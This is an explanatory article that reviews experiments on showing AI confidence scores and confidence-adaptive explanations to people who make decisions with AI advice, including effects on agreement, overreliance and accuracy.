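# Explaining AI advice according to the AI's confidence: effects on agreement and on accuracy

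## Explanations, confidence scores and reliance on AI advice

AI advice is an answer that an AI system recommends to a person who makes the final decision. For example, doctors may get suggested diagnoses, and judges may get estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. The advice often comes with a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and sometimes with an explanation, which gives reasons for the answer. A confidence-adaptive explanation policy is a rule for deciding, based on the AI's confidence, whether to explain the advice or what to include in the explanation. Designers of such rules want people to follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

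*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people sorted reviews into mostly positive and mostly negative ones. One book review opened with praise but ended on a negative note, and the AI wrongly labeled it positive with 62.7% confidence. The display beside a review depends on the policy and its threshold, the confidence level at which the policy switches from one display to another. For book reviews, the threshold was 88.9%. The table applies six rules to this review and, for comparison, to an imaginary one that the AI labels with 95% confidence.

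| Rule | Review at 62.7% (below the threshold) | Review at 95% (above it) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Label and score | Label and score |
| Always explain | Label, score, praise highlighted | Label, score, support for the label highlighted |
| Always explain both answers | Label, score, praise and criticism highlighted | Label, score, support for both answers highlighted |
| Explain only below the threshold | Label, score, praise highlighted | Label and score |
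| Add a counter-argument below the threshold | Label, score, praise and criticism highlighted | Label, score, support for the label highlighted |
| Explain only above the threshold | Label and score | Label, score, support for the label highlighted |

On the mislabeled review, the six rules produce only three different screens. For example, a rule that explains only below the threshold produces the same screen as one that always explains. The rules differ in how often they show each screen across many items, so a fair comparison needs items on both sides of the threshold, and the outcome will depend on where the threshold is set. Bansal and colleagues, who devised the rule with the counter-argument, used the median confidence of their items, which put half the reviews on each side. Because a median depends on the set of items, a confidence of 62.7% could count as high in a set of harder reviews.

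In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) built a system for a simulated smartwatch that showed explanations automatically only when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. A language model recommended digital actions, such as opening a playlist. When its confidence was higher, users could still open the explanation with a button. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the opposite policy, explaining medical advice only when the AI's confidence exceeded its 85th percentile. No participant in their experiment worked under this policy; they calculated its effects from the experiment's data.

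*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explaining the AI's verdict with explaining its uncertainty. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) bases explanations on the user's trust, with a supporting explanation when trust is low. A more drastic approach is to use the AI's confidence to determine whether the person or the machine makes the decision.

### Confidence and calibration

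Confidence here means the AI's stated probability that its recommended answer is right, not how certain the person feels. For a classifier with a fixed list of answers, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used the probability that the model assigned to its most likely answer. They showed it to participants as the number of times out of 10 that the model is correct on similar cases. With two possible answers, this probability cannot fall below 50%, so 62.7% is rather low. Language models such as chatbots have no fixed list of answers, and researchers often ask them to state their confidence as a percentage.

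An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If the review classifier is well calibrated, about 63 of every 100 labels it gives at 62.7% confidence are right and about 37 are wrong, so one mistake at that level is not evidence of bad calibration. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes overconfidence as common in modern neural networks.

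ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two measures that are easy to work by hand. Let p be the stated probability and y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration gap is the average of p − y over all items, and a positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. The mislabeled review contributes 0.627 to the gap and 0.393 to the Brier score. The gap can hide errors that cancel out, which the squares in the Brier score prevent.

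An adaptive policy needs confidence that is well calibrated and also generally higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 84% of items and reports 84% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold would put all of its items on the same side.

### What counts as an explanation

In the review task, the explanation is highlighted text. A method such as LIME estimates how strongly each word pushes the classifier toward "positive" or "negative", and the screen colors the most influential words. (For the review above, one of the researchers picked whole sentences by hand.) For data in tables, the explanation uses feature weights. If an AI predicts a person's income from attributes such as age, occupation and working hours, the weights show how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggested that in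 a doubtful case no attribute might stand out, and that this could itself make the reader more cautious.

Written reasons are a third kind of explanation, and they leave the most room for persuasion. In one item from Khanna and colleagues, a 68-year-old man with an earlier heart attack needs a lipid-lowering drug, and the AI gives 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. The explanation uses his laboratory values to support atorvastatin first, but it also includes the fact that fenofibrate is particularly effective against very high triglycerides, which the patient has. This concession is close to a counter-argument, which is an explanation that supports an answer the AI doesn't recommend, but the passage as a whole still supports the recommendation.

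### Agreement, reliance and accuracy

Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Agreement can change while accuracy stays the same. In the invented example below, an AI labels ten reviews with confidence barely above 50%, and five of the labels are right.

| Review | AI's label | Reader sees the score alone | Reader also sees a counter-argument |
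|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Follows, right | Follows, right |
| 5 | Right | Follows, right | Rejects, wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | Follows, wrong | Rejects, right |
| 7–9 | Wrong | Follows, wrong | Follows, wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Rejects, right | Rejects, right |
| **Agreement** | | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Accuracy** | | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The counter-argument leads the reader to reject two more labels, the wrong one on review 6 and the correct one on review 5. Overreliance, following the advice when it is wrong, falls from four of the five wrong labels to three. Underreliance, rejecting the advice when it is correct, rises from none of the five correct labels to one.

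Discrimination is the difference between how often a person follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. With the score alone, the reader follows 100% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, a difference of 20 percentage points. With the counter-argument, these rates fall to 80% and 60%. The difference is still 20 points, so the reader is more skeptical but no better at picking out the wrong labels.

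Reliance is harder to observe than agreement, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point and infers reliance only from cases where the person's first answer, given before any advice, conflicts with the AI's. Under this approach, overreliance means giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define it more broadly, as accepting any wrong recommendation. The broader definition is more practical here because some studies, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues, showed the advice together with the review and so recorded no first answer.

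Both definitions judge a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair to the reader. If a reader working alone would get only half of such reviews right, following a 62.7% label is the better choice, even when the label turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes calling reliance appropriate whenever the AI is *expected* to do better than the person. This is fairer, but experimenters then have to estimate what the reader could have expected, and outcome-based counts remain easier to compare between studies.

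Bansal and colleagues argue for a standard of complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, because many earlier successes of explanations fall short of it. In one task they cite, people who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with AI help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%, so removing the people would have improved the result. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow its advice more often raises their accuracy, whether or not it improves their judgment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, note that a gain in team accuracy can come from following right advice more often or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong, and that the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which.

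### Why adapt to confidence

If an AI's confidence is well calibrated, its mistakes are concentrated among its low-confidence recommendations. Of 50 recommendations made at 60% confidence, about 20 will be wrong, compared with about 2 of 50 made at 96%. Explaining only the first 50 covers about 20 of the 22 errors with half as many explanations. The other two are high-confidence errors, which are wrong recommendations made with confidence above the threshold for explanation. A policy that adds scrutiny only below that threshold does not help users catch them.

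Bansal and colleagues took the link between low confidence and mistakes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which uses a classifier's highest output probability as a basic error detector. The same paper reports that this probability is misleading when read in isolation. For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, but also overconfidence that grows with task difficulty. Inflated scores could therefore put hard items above a confidence threshold. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds no clear difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones.

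Differences between models may explain some of this disagreement. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 language models from 2025 and early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence covered the full range and was clearly higher on right answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence was either near 25% or between 80% and 100% in nearly all its responses, and its Brier score was 0.367, against 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A designer therefore has to check the particular model before relying on a confidence threshold.

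Explanations also cost time and attention. In the smartwatch study, prose explanations added about 4.6 seconds to the time people took to accept or dismiss a recommendation, and a structured version with four short components added about 1.9. Nor is the attention free. The eye-tracking study in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations drew participants' gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the matter as a trade-off: if checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people will sometimes skip the check and accept the answer. Saving explanations for doubtful items would at least spend the effort where a mistake is likely. (Highlights may be an exception on cost, since a hurried reader can jump between them, though in the book review that reader might never reach the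 negative ending.)

Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes its explanation from the case in front of it, without access to the correct answer, so its reasons for wrong advice are as fluent as its reasons for right advice. Explaining every item would therefore persuade people who take good reasoning as a sign of accuracy to follow both right and wrong advice more often.

This last argument supports some low-confidence rules more than others. If explanations mainly persuade, then a policy of explaining only below the threshold persuades people in the cases where the AI is most often wrong. Its defenders have to assume that people will use the explanation to check the advice. Khanna and colleagues' reverse rule is based on the opposite assumption and reserves explanations for advice that is probably right. Showing a counter-argument at low confidence avoids the problem, because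 it gives the reader reasons to doubt the recommendation when doubt is justified. Bansal and colleagues had in mind an efficient assistant who mentions doubts and alternatives only when there are some.

The hypothesis is that people who get a counter-argument or an explanation only with low-confidence advice will reject more wrong recommendations, keep following the right ones, and make more accurate final decisions than people who see the same advice and confidence scores without such a rule. A drop in agreement with right and wrong advice alike would not be enough to confirm it.

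## Displaying the AI's confidence without an explanation

A confidence score is easy to add to AI advice, since most classifiers already compute one. If the score alone leads people to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, an explanation would add little. Zhang and colleagues tested scores and explanations separately on one task, with participants who were a little less accurate than the AI.

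### Scores and explanations on the same task

Participants guessed whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight of the person's attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and beside each one, how many out of 10 people with that attribute earned more than that amount. The participants were crowd workers with no expertise in predicting incomes, so the researchers added these numbers and 20 practice rounds to bring them closer to the AI's level. In each of 40 main rounds, participants answered alone, then saw information from the AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

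The first experiment put 72 people into eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether they saw the confidence score, whether they saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and whether the AI had access to marital status. The researchers drew eight of the 40 cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. This gave participants many more low-confidence cases than a random draw and lowered the AI's accuracy from about 84% to 75%, which is about what a well-calibrated AI should score, because the midpoints of the five bands average 75%. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

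Besides agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured switching, which is how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's when the two differed. For the groups that could not see the AI's answer, it was how often they let the AI decide. Without confidence scores, people switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. With scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and there was little difference below that, apart from a hint of extra caution under 60%. Agreement followed the same pattern less strongly, with a wider gap between high-confidence and low-confidence advice when people saw the scores (p = .005). The scores had this effect even on people who had to delegate without seeing the AI's answer.

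Showing confidence scores did not significantly change final accuracy. Participants did no better than the AI alone on low-confidence cases, where the researchers had expected human judgment to help.

The second experiment replaced the confidence score with an explanation. Nine new participants saw a bar chart, calculated with the Shapley method, of how much each attribute pushed the prediction toward a higher or lower income. The researchers compared them with the two matching groups from the first experiment, one that saw scores and one that saw neither scores nor explanations. The explanation group's rate of switching was about the same at every confidence level and did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw neither (p = .66). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, and if anything it was lower with explanations.

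With nine people per group, this comparison could easily miss a modest effect. The explanation group also never saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show what adding an explanation to a score would do. Still, Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason why participants couldn't easily tell from the charts when the AI's confidence was low. Participants had to add up the bars and see that they nearly canceled out to notice that a prediction was a close call. Someone who only checked whether the longest bar made sense would often see marital status, which looks like a sensible reason at any level of confidence.

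Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why showing the AI's confidence did not make people more accurate. When the AI's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so being more willing to switch to its answer changed few of their answers. When it was low, there was more room for human judgment, but the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller at low confidence. Unless they could tell which of their own answers were good, their best strategy was to accept the AI's answer every time, even when its confidence was low. Some participants were told that they knew the person's marital status and the AI did not, but this made no significant difference to how often they switched. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether experts with knowledge of their own would benefit.

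### When the person is unsure and the AI is sure

If overlapping errors are the problem, AI advice should help most on cases where the person is struggling and the AI isn't. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, tested this with the same census data, raising the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. They chose cases where people tended to feel either sure or unsure and the model's confidence was either above 80% or below 65%. Each participant judged four cases from each of the four combinations, and the model was again right on 75%. The paper gives the number of participants as 120 in the abstract and 112 in the methods section. They were divided into four groups. One group saw only the prediction, the second also saw the confidence score, the third also saw how well the model recognized each income class, and the fourth saw all of this plus explanations.

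Accuracy rose mainly where the person was unsure and the model was confident, and the rise was significant in three of the four groups. One of those three groups saw only the prediction, so its members improved on these cases without seeing the model's confidence. The pattern therefore shows where advice is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that people need to see the confidence score to benefit.

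Papantonis and Belle nonetheless conclude that uncertainty estimates are enough to raise accuracy, because the final accuracy of all three groups with scores was significantly above the model's 75%, while that of the prediction-only group wasn't. But this doesn't test whether people with scores did better than people without them. Two of the three groups with scores were also more accurate than the prediction-only group before receiving any help. The switching figures, which the researchers did not test statistically, count against the conclusion, because people who saw the score were more reluctant to switch but no better at choosing when. People who saw only predictions switched 50% of the time, and 70% of their changed answers were right. Those who also saw the score switched 37% of the time, and 67% of their changed answers were right.

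The explanations improved understanding. When asked which attribute had most influenced the prediction for a particular person, 64% of the explanation group answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. This better understanding did not further improve accuracy. When both the person and the model were confident, the explanation group became slightly but significantly less accurate after seeing the model's help.

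### When showing the score makes people less accurate

The confidence score did no harm in either income study, but *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) found a case where it did. The 135 participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Each person sorted 192 images with advice from one of three classifiers. Classifier A was worse than people at the task, B was about as good, and C was better. Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. About half saw only the AI's top choice highlighted, and the rest saw the categories colored in darker or lighter green according to the AI's confidence in each.

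Displaying confidence raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with classifier C and lowered them by 23% with A. It had no significant effect with B. For example, if 70% of answers were right without the display, about 73% would be right with C's confidence displayed and about 64% with A's.

Displaying the AI's confidence raised the odds that people changed their first answer by 56% with classifier A and 41% with B, and lowered them by 30% with C, the strongest of the three. The display left people worse off with the weakest classifier, where they switched more often, and better off with C, where they switched less.

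Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that classifier A's colors misled people because A was the worst calibrated, with the largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy, since A was also the least accurate classifier. The colored display also showed the AI's second and third choices, so some of the extra switching may have come from seeing alternatives.

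### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose two perfectly calibrated AIs each answer 100 questions and get 75 right, and a person working alone gets 70% right on every kind of question.

| Stated confidence | Best use of the advice | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on all 100 | Follow all of it | 75 |
| 90% on 50, 60% on the other 50 | Follow the first 50, answer the rest alone | 45 + 35 = 80 |

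The two AIs have the same average confidence, but only the second lets the person identify which advice is worth replacing. The five extra right answers also depend on how well the person does on the doubtful questions. If those questions are hard for the person too, they might get only 54% of them right on their own, which would be 27 right answers instead of the AI's 30.

The second AI differs in its metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which an AI's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measure this with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are right, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

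They also calculate how accurate an ideal user could be. Such a user finds the confidence level at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the user is, follows the AI above that level, and ignores it below. If c is the person's accuracy alone and θ is the AI's, the accuracy of the final decisions is

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.

Here d is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and its average confidence when it is wrong, in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit x is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The first term covers the cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those where the person follows the AI and the AI is right. The AUC equals Φ(d/√2).

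Li and Steyvers then ran an experiment with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of colored dots and picked the most common of four colors. Participants answered, then saw the AI's answer and confidence. They could revise their answer before learning the right one. Each did this 100 times with one of five AIs, whose accuracy and sensitivity the researchers had set in advance. The last column below gives the formula's result for a person who is right 55% of the time, the participants' average before seeing advice.

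| AI's accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Among the four AIs that were right 66% of the time, better separation alone took final accuracy from 67% to 78%. The AI in the last row was no better than the participants, yet it helped them more than three AIs that were 11 points more accurate. People also came close to the ideal, with no explanation of any kind. (They could slightly exceed the last column because the formula treats a person as equally accurate on every item, while real people know that some of their answers are guesses.)

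This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose participants also saw informative scores and gained nothing from them. A possible reason is that the formula assumes a person is as likely to be right when the AI is unsure as when it is sure. This was nearly true in the dot task, where every animation had 150 dots of one color and 100 of each of the others, so low confidence did not indicate a harder item, as it did in the income task. The scores in the dot task also had an AUC of 0.99, far higher than a designer can usually expect, and participants got feedback after every round, which could teach them how far to trust the scores.

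For a confidence-adaptive policy, sensitivity also matters more than calibration in practice. Designers can often repair calibration after training with a method such as Platt scaling, which converts a model's scores into more realistic probabilities. This normally leaves the order of the items unchanged, so a threshold at the median confidence would still select the same items for an explanation. Improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training, according to Li and Steyvers. More accurate models tend to be more sensitive. Among 102 variants of open language models, accuracy on a reading test correlated with AUC at 0.84, though three versions of Llama had low accuracy but a high AUC.

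### What badly calibrated scores do

Most people take a stated percentage at face value, so calibration still matters. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

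| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Inflated confidence scores increased overreliance and deflated scores increased underreliance, and each reduced the potential gain by about five points. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized the miscalibration.

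In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback during the practice phase. About three quarters of participants with a badly calibrated AI now identified the problem. However, they also lost trust in its answers, which were as good as before, and rejected too many of them. Final results did not improve significantly. Correcting for a biased confidence score requires distrusting the score while still trusting the advice, which participants did not manage to do.

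*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast. In the study, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five options, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labeled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with "calibrated" advice and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" advice.

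Fregosi and colleagues call an item calibrated if the AI is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Calibration usually describes many answers together, and the researchers varied something closer to sensitivity. The confidence label correctly indicated whether the advice was right on the eight calibrated puzzles and indicated the opposite on the seven miscalibrated ones.

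The results are consistent with people simply following high-confidence advice and ignoring low-confidence advice. Fregosi and colleagues' index of automation bias, the tendency to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The figures match because the index counts only wrong advice, which is by definition miscalibrated when its confidence is high. The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness, since they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). That would be hard to reconcile with how readily they accepted wrong advice given with high confidence. The 20-point figure should also be treated with some caution, because all participants had the same puzzles in the same order,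 and the calibrated and miscalibrated advice came with different puzzles.

Accurate confidence scores may not always be the most helpful. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which inflating the AI's displayed confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people otherwise give advice too little weight, but a designer would need to know that about the users before inflating the scores.

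People also judge an AI by its record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy that users observed affected their acceptance of advice more than stated confidence did. Papantonis and Belle's third group had learned that the model recognized 91% of people who earned less than $100,000. When these participants were unsure and the model was sure that someone earned less than that, they switched to its answer 89% of the time, compared with 60% for the group with only the score. Studies that give feedback after every round, as several of these did, may therefore measure the effects of both the score and what people have learned about the AI.

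### The baseline for an adaptive explanation

A test of a confidence-adaptive explanation needs a comparison group that sees the same advice and confidence scores on the same items, but no explanations. If the comparison group sees only the advice, some of the difference could come from the scores. The room for improvement over the proper baseline depends on the task. In the dot experiment, people with highly informative scores were already within a few points of the ideal, so there was almost no room for an explanation to help. There was more room in the income task, because people with scores did no better than the AI alone, even where its confidence was lowest.

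When people can see the AI's confidence score, the appearance of an explanation below the threshold adds no information about whether the advice is right, because the score already determines when explanations appear. Any gain over showing only the advice and score has to come from the explanation's content or from the closer attention it prompts. In the income task, the explanation would have to help people find the right answer in cases where their own judgment was no better than the AI's. The 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues can measure such a gain directly because it included a group that saw only the advice and scores.

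## The 2021 experiment that added a counter-argument when the AI was unsure

Under the adaptive rule in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants always saw an explanation for the AI's answer. When the AI's confidence was below the threshold, they also saw a counter-argument supporting the answer the AI rated second most likely, which for a review was the other label.

The adaptive rule always showed an explanation and changed only what it contained. No group used a show-or-hide rule, which shows an explanation only when the AI's confidence is below the threshold. The two rules differ most when the AI is confident but wrong. The adaptive rule then shows the reader a wrong label and an argument for it, while a show-or-hide rule would show only the label.

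### The pilot behind the rule

The idea came from a pilot in which 150 crowd workers each labeled 50 beer reviews as positive or negative. A simple classifier (a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for every word) supplied a label and a confidence score. One group of 50 workers saw only the label and score, a second group of 50 also saw the words that most supported that label, and the remaining 50 saw the words that supported each of the two labels.

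Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's label slightly raised accuracy when the label was right and lowered it when the label was wrong. In both cases, people followed the advice more when it was explained. Explaining both labels made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also helped less when the AI was right. The researchers link the persuasive effect of explanations to a 1991 paper by the psychologist Derek Koehler on how explaining a claim makes people more confident that it is true.

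The adaptive rule is meant to use each display in the cases where it works better, with the AI's confidence as a proxy for whether the label is right. The design is reasonable, but the pilot gave it modest support because it used small groups and a single task and found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

Participants also complained that the highlights sometimes made no intuitive sense or did not seem to fit the AI's label. Poor explanations alone could therefore have caused the problem. For the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues switched to a stronger model and added explanations made by one of the researchers, which they intended as an upper limit on quality.

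### Three tasks with a comparable human and AI

The main experiment used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. To answer LSAT questions, people must recognize how arguments support or contradict each other, but they don't need specialized knowledge.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
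| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AI alone | 84% right | 84% right | 65% right |
| People alone, in preliminary tests | 87% right | 85% right | 67% right |
| Threshold | 89.2% | 88.9% | Not stated |
| Time per item | About 17 seconds | About 17 seconds | About a minute |
| Participants | 566 | 552 | 508 |

Bansal and colleagues measured how well people did alone and then chose items on which the AI did about equally well, so that people could not gain much simply by copying it. They also left out ambiguous reviews, since nobody can score a decision without a clear right answer. Excluding these reviews may have made it harder to show a benefit from the adaptive rule. A counter-argument seems most useful when a review has strong evidence on both sides, and a sample without ambiguous reviews probably contains fewer such cases.

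For all three tasks, the AI was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further trained on that task. Its raw confidence scores on reviews were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them with isotonic regression. This method replaces each raw score with how often the model is right at that level of confidence on separate data, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one.

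The median threshold was near 89%, so the rule treated an AI that was 88% sure as unsure. As a result, most of the counter-arguments appeared beside correct labels (18 of 25 in each review task). Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that one might learn a better threshold from data but left this to later work.

The AI-made explanations for reviews came from LIME, which human judges had ranked highest among several systems when combined with RoBERTa. For the expert version, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing passage for each of the two labels. The researchers had no automatic method that could produce reasonable explanations for LSAT questions, so one of them wrote them all. For the correct answers, the researcher took the reasoning from a test-preparation book and cut it to two sentences at most. For the wrong answers, the researcher wrote supporting arguments in the same tone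 and at the same length.

The expert explanations were therefore good in the sense that each made the best short case for an answer, even a wrong one. Looking for weak explanations would have given readers little help in recognizing bad advice.

Unlike the review task, the LSAT task had four options, so the runner-up could be wrong too, and a reader who accepted the counter-argument might exchange one wrong answer for another. The LSAT screen also rescaled the scores of the top two answers to add up to 100%, which overstated the AI's confidence that its answer was right. If the AI gave its options 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, for example, the screen would show 60% and 40%.

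### Groups, pay and feedback

Each participant did one task in one group. On the review tasks there were six groups:

- people working alone;
- people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score;
- people who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer;
- people who saw explanations of both answers on every review;
- people under the adaptive rule with explanations from LIME;
- people under the adaptive rule with explanations from a researcher.

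The LSAT task had five groups because all of its explanations came from a researcher. Everyone who got advice also saw the score.

The total of 1,626 participants is the sum of the three tasks (566, 552 and 508). Bansal and colleagues describe these as the people they recruited and report that only 35% of the LSAT recruits passed the screening. That would leave about 178 of the 508 people in the LSAT task, far too few for the 100 per group that they also report. The figures fit better if they are the numbers of people who finished, which would give 92 to 102 per group.

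Participants on the review tasks got $0.50 for taking part, $0.25 for a survey and $0.05 for each correct decision. They earned another $0.50 if they got more than 90% right, or $1.00 for more than 95%. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, and the smaller bonus required 46, so nobody could earn a bonus by always agreeing with the AI. The LSAT task paid $0.30 per correct answer, with bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%. Someone who copied all the AI's LSAT answers would have earned the $2 bonus, so the pay did less to discourage blind agreement on that task.

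Everyone on a task saw the same items in the same order. After each item of the review tasks, participants learned whether their decision was right, and a running display showed their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues describe the LSAT procedure as very similar. Few real settings give feedback so quickly. A doctor, for example, may wait weeks to find out whether a suggested diagnosis was right.

### No measurable gain in accuracy

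Showing people the AI's answer and confidence score was enough to produce complementary performance, meaning that they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and score were right 89% of the time. The same display raised accuracy over people alone by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions. Every other group with AI advice also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

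Explanations added nothing measurable to this. On beer reviews, the group that also saw an explanation of the AI's answer was right 88% of the time, one percentage point less than the score group. The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons. A value below .05 would usually count as significant, but Bansal and colleagues applied a stricter standard because they ran many tests.

| Comparison of accuracy | Beer | Book | LSAT |
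|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer explained, against score only | .24 | .22 | .64 |
| AI's answer explained, against both answers explained | .40 | .42 | .68 |
| Adaptive rule, against score only | .31 | .28 | .87 |
| Adaptive rule with expert explanations, against the same rule with LIME | .19 | .43 | – |

Bansal and colleagues had predicted that explaining the AI's answer would work better than explaining both answers, that the adaptive rule would improve accuracy, and that better explanations would improve it further. The data supported none of these predictions. The results are consistent with their remaining prediction, that explaining the AI's answer would do about as well as showing the score, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

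For these beer reviews and this kind of participant, the experiment comes close to ruling out a useful gain from adaptive explanations. The adaptive group's average was roughly 0.8 points below the score group's. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points in the score group and 6 points in the group that saw the AI's answer explained. If the adaptive group varied about as much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.4 points worse to 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 points is less than half a review out of 50. The score group still made between five and six mistakes per person, so there was room to improve.

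This conclusion is less certain for the LSAT. Each person answered only 20 questions, so one lucky guess changed their score by five points, and a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

The result for expert explanations surprised the researchers, who had expected quality to matter. They suggest that making explanations as convincing as possible, as many methods try to do, may be the wrong aim. They prefer the example of an interpretable system for predicting deaths from pneumonia. Its explanations showed doctors that it had learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk, which they could see was a mistake. An explanation like that is useful because it can expose a fault, whereas a well-chosen sentence of praise from a negative book review can hide one.

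### Lower agreement when the AI was unsure

Bansal and colleagues split each set of items at the confidence threshold and compared how often people's final decisions matched the AI's recommendation. Below the threshold, people under the adaptive rule agreed with the AI less often on all three tasks than people who saw an explanation only for the AI's answer. The researchers call the overall pattern suggestive evidence that people considered the AI more when it was confident and relied more on themselves when it wasn't, but they give no significance test for it.

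This comparison is weaker evidence for the rule than it first appears, because explaining only the AI's answer tends to increase agreement, as both the pilot and the main experiment found. The adaptive group may have agreed less simply because it avoided some of that increase. Only a comparison of the adaptive group with the score group on the low-confidence items could show whether a counter-argument makes people more careful than no explanation does. Bansal and colleagues do not describe that comparison in their account of agreement.

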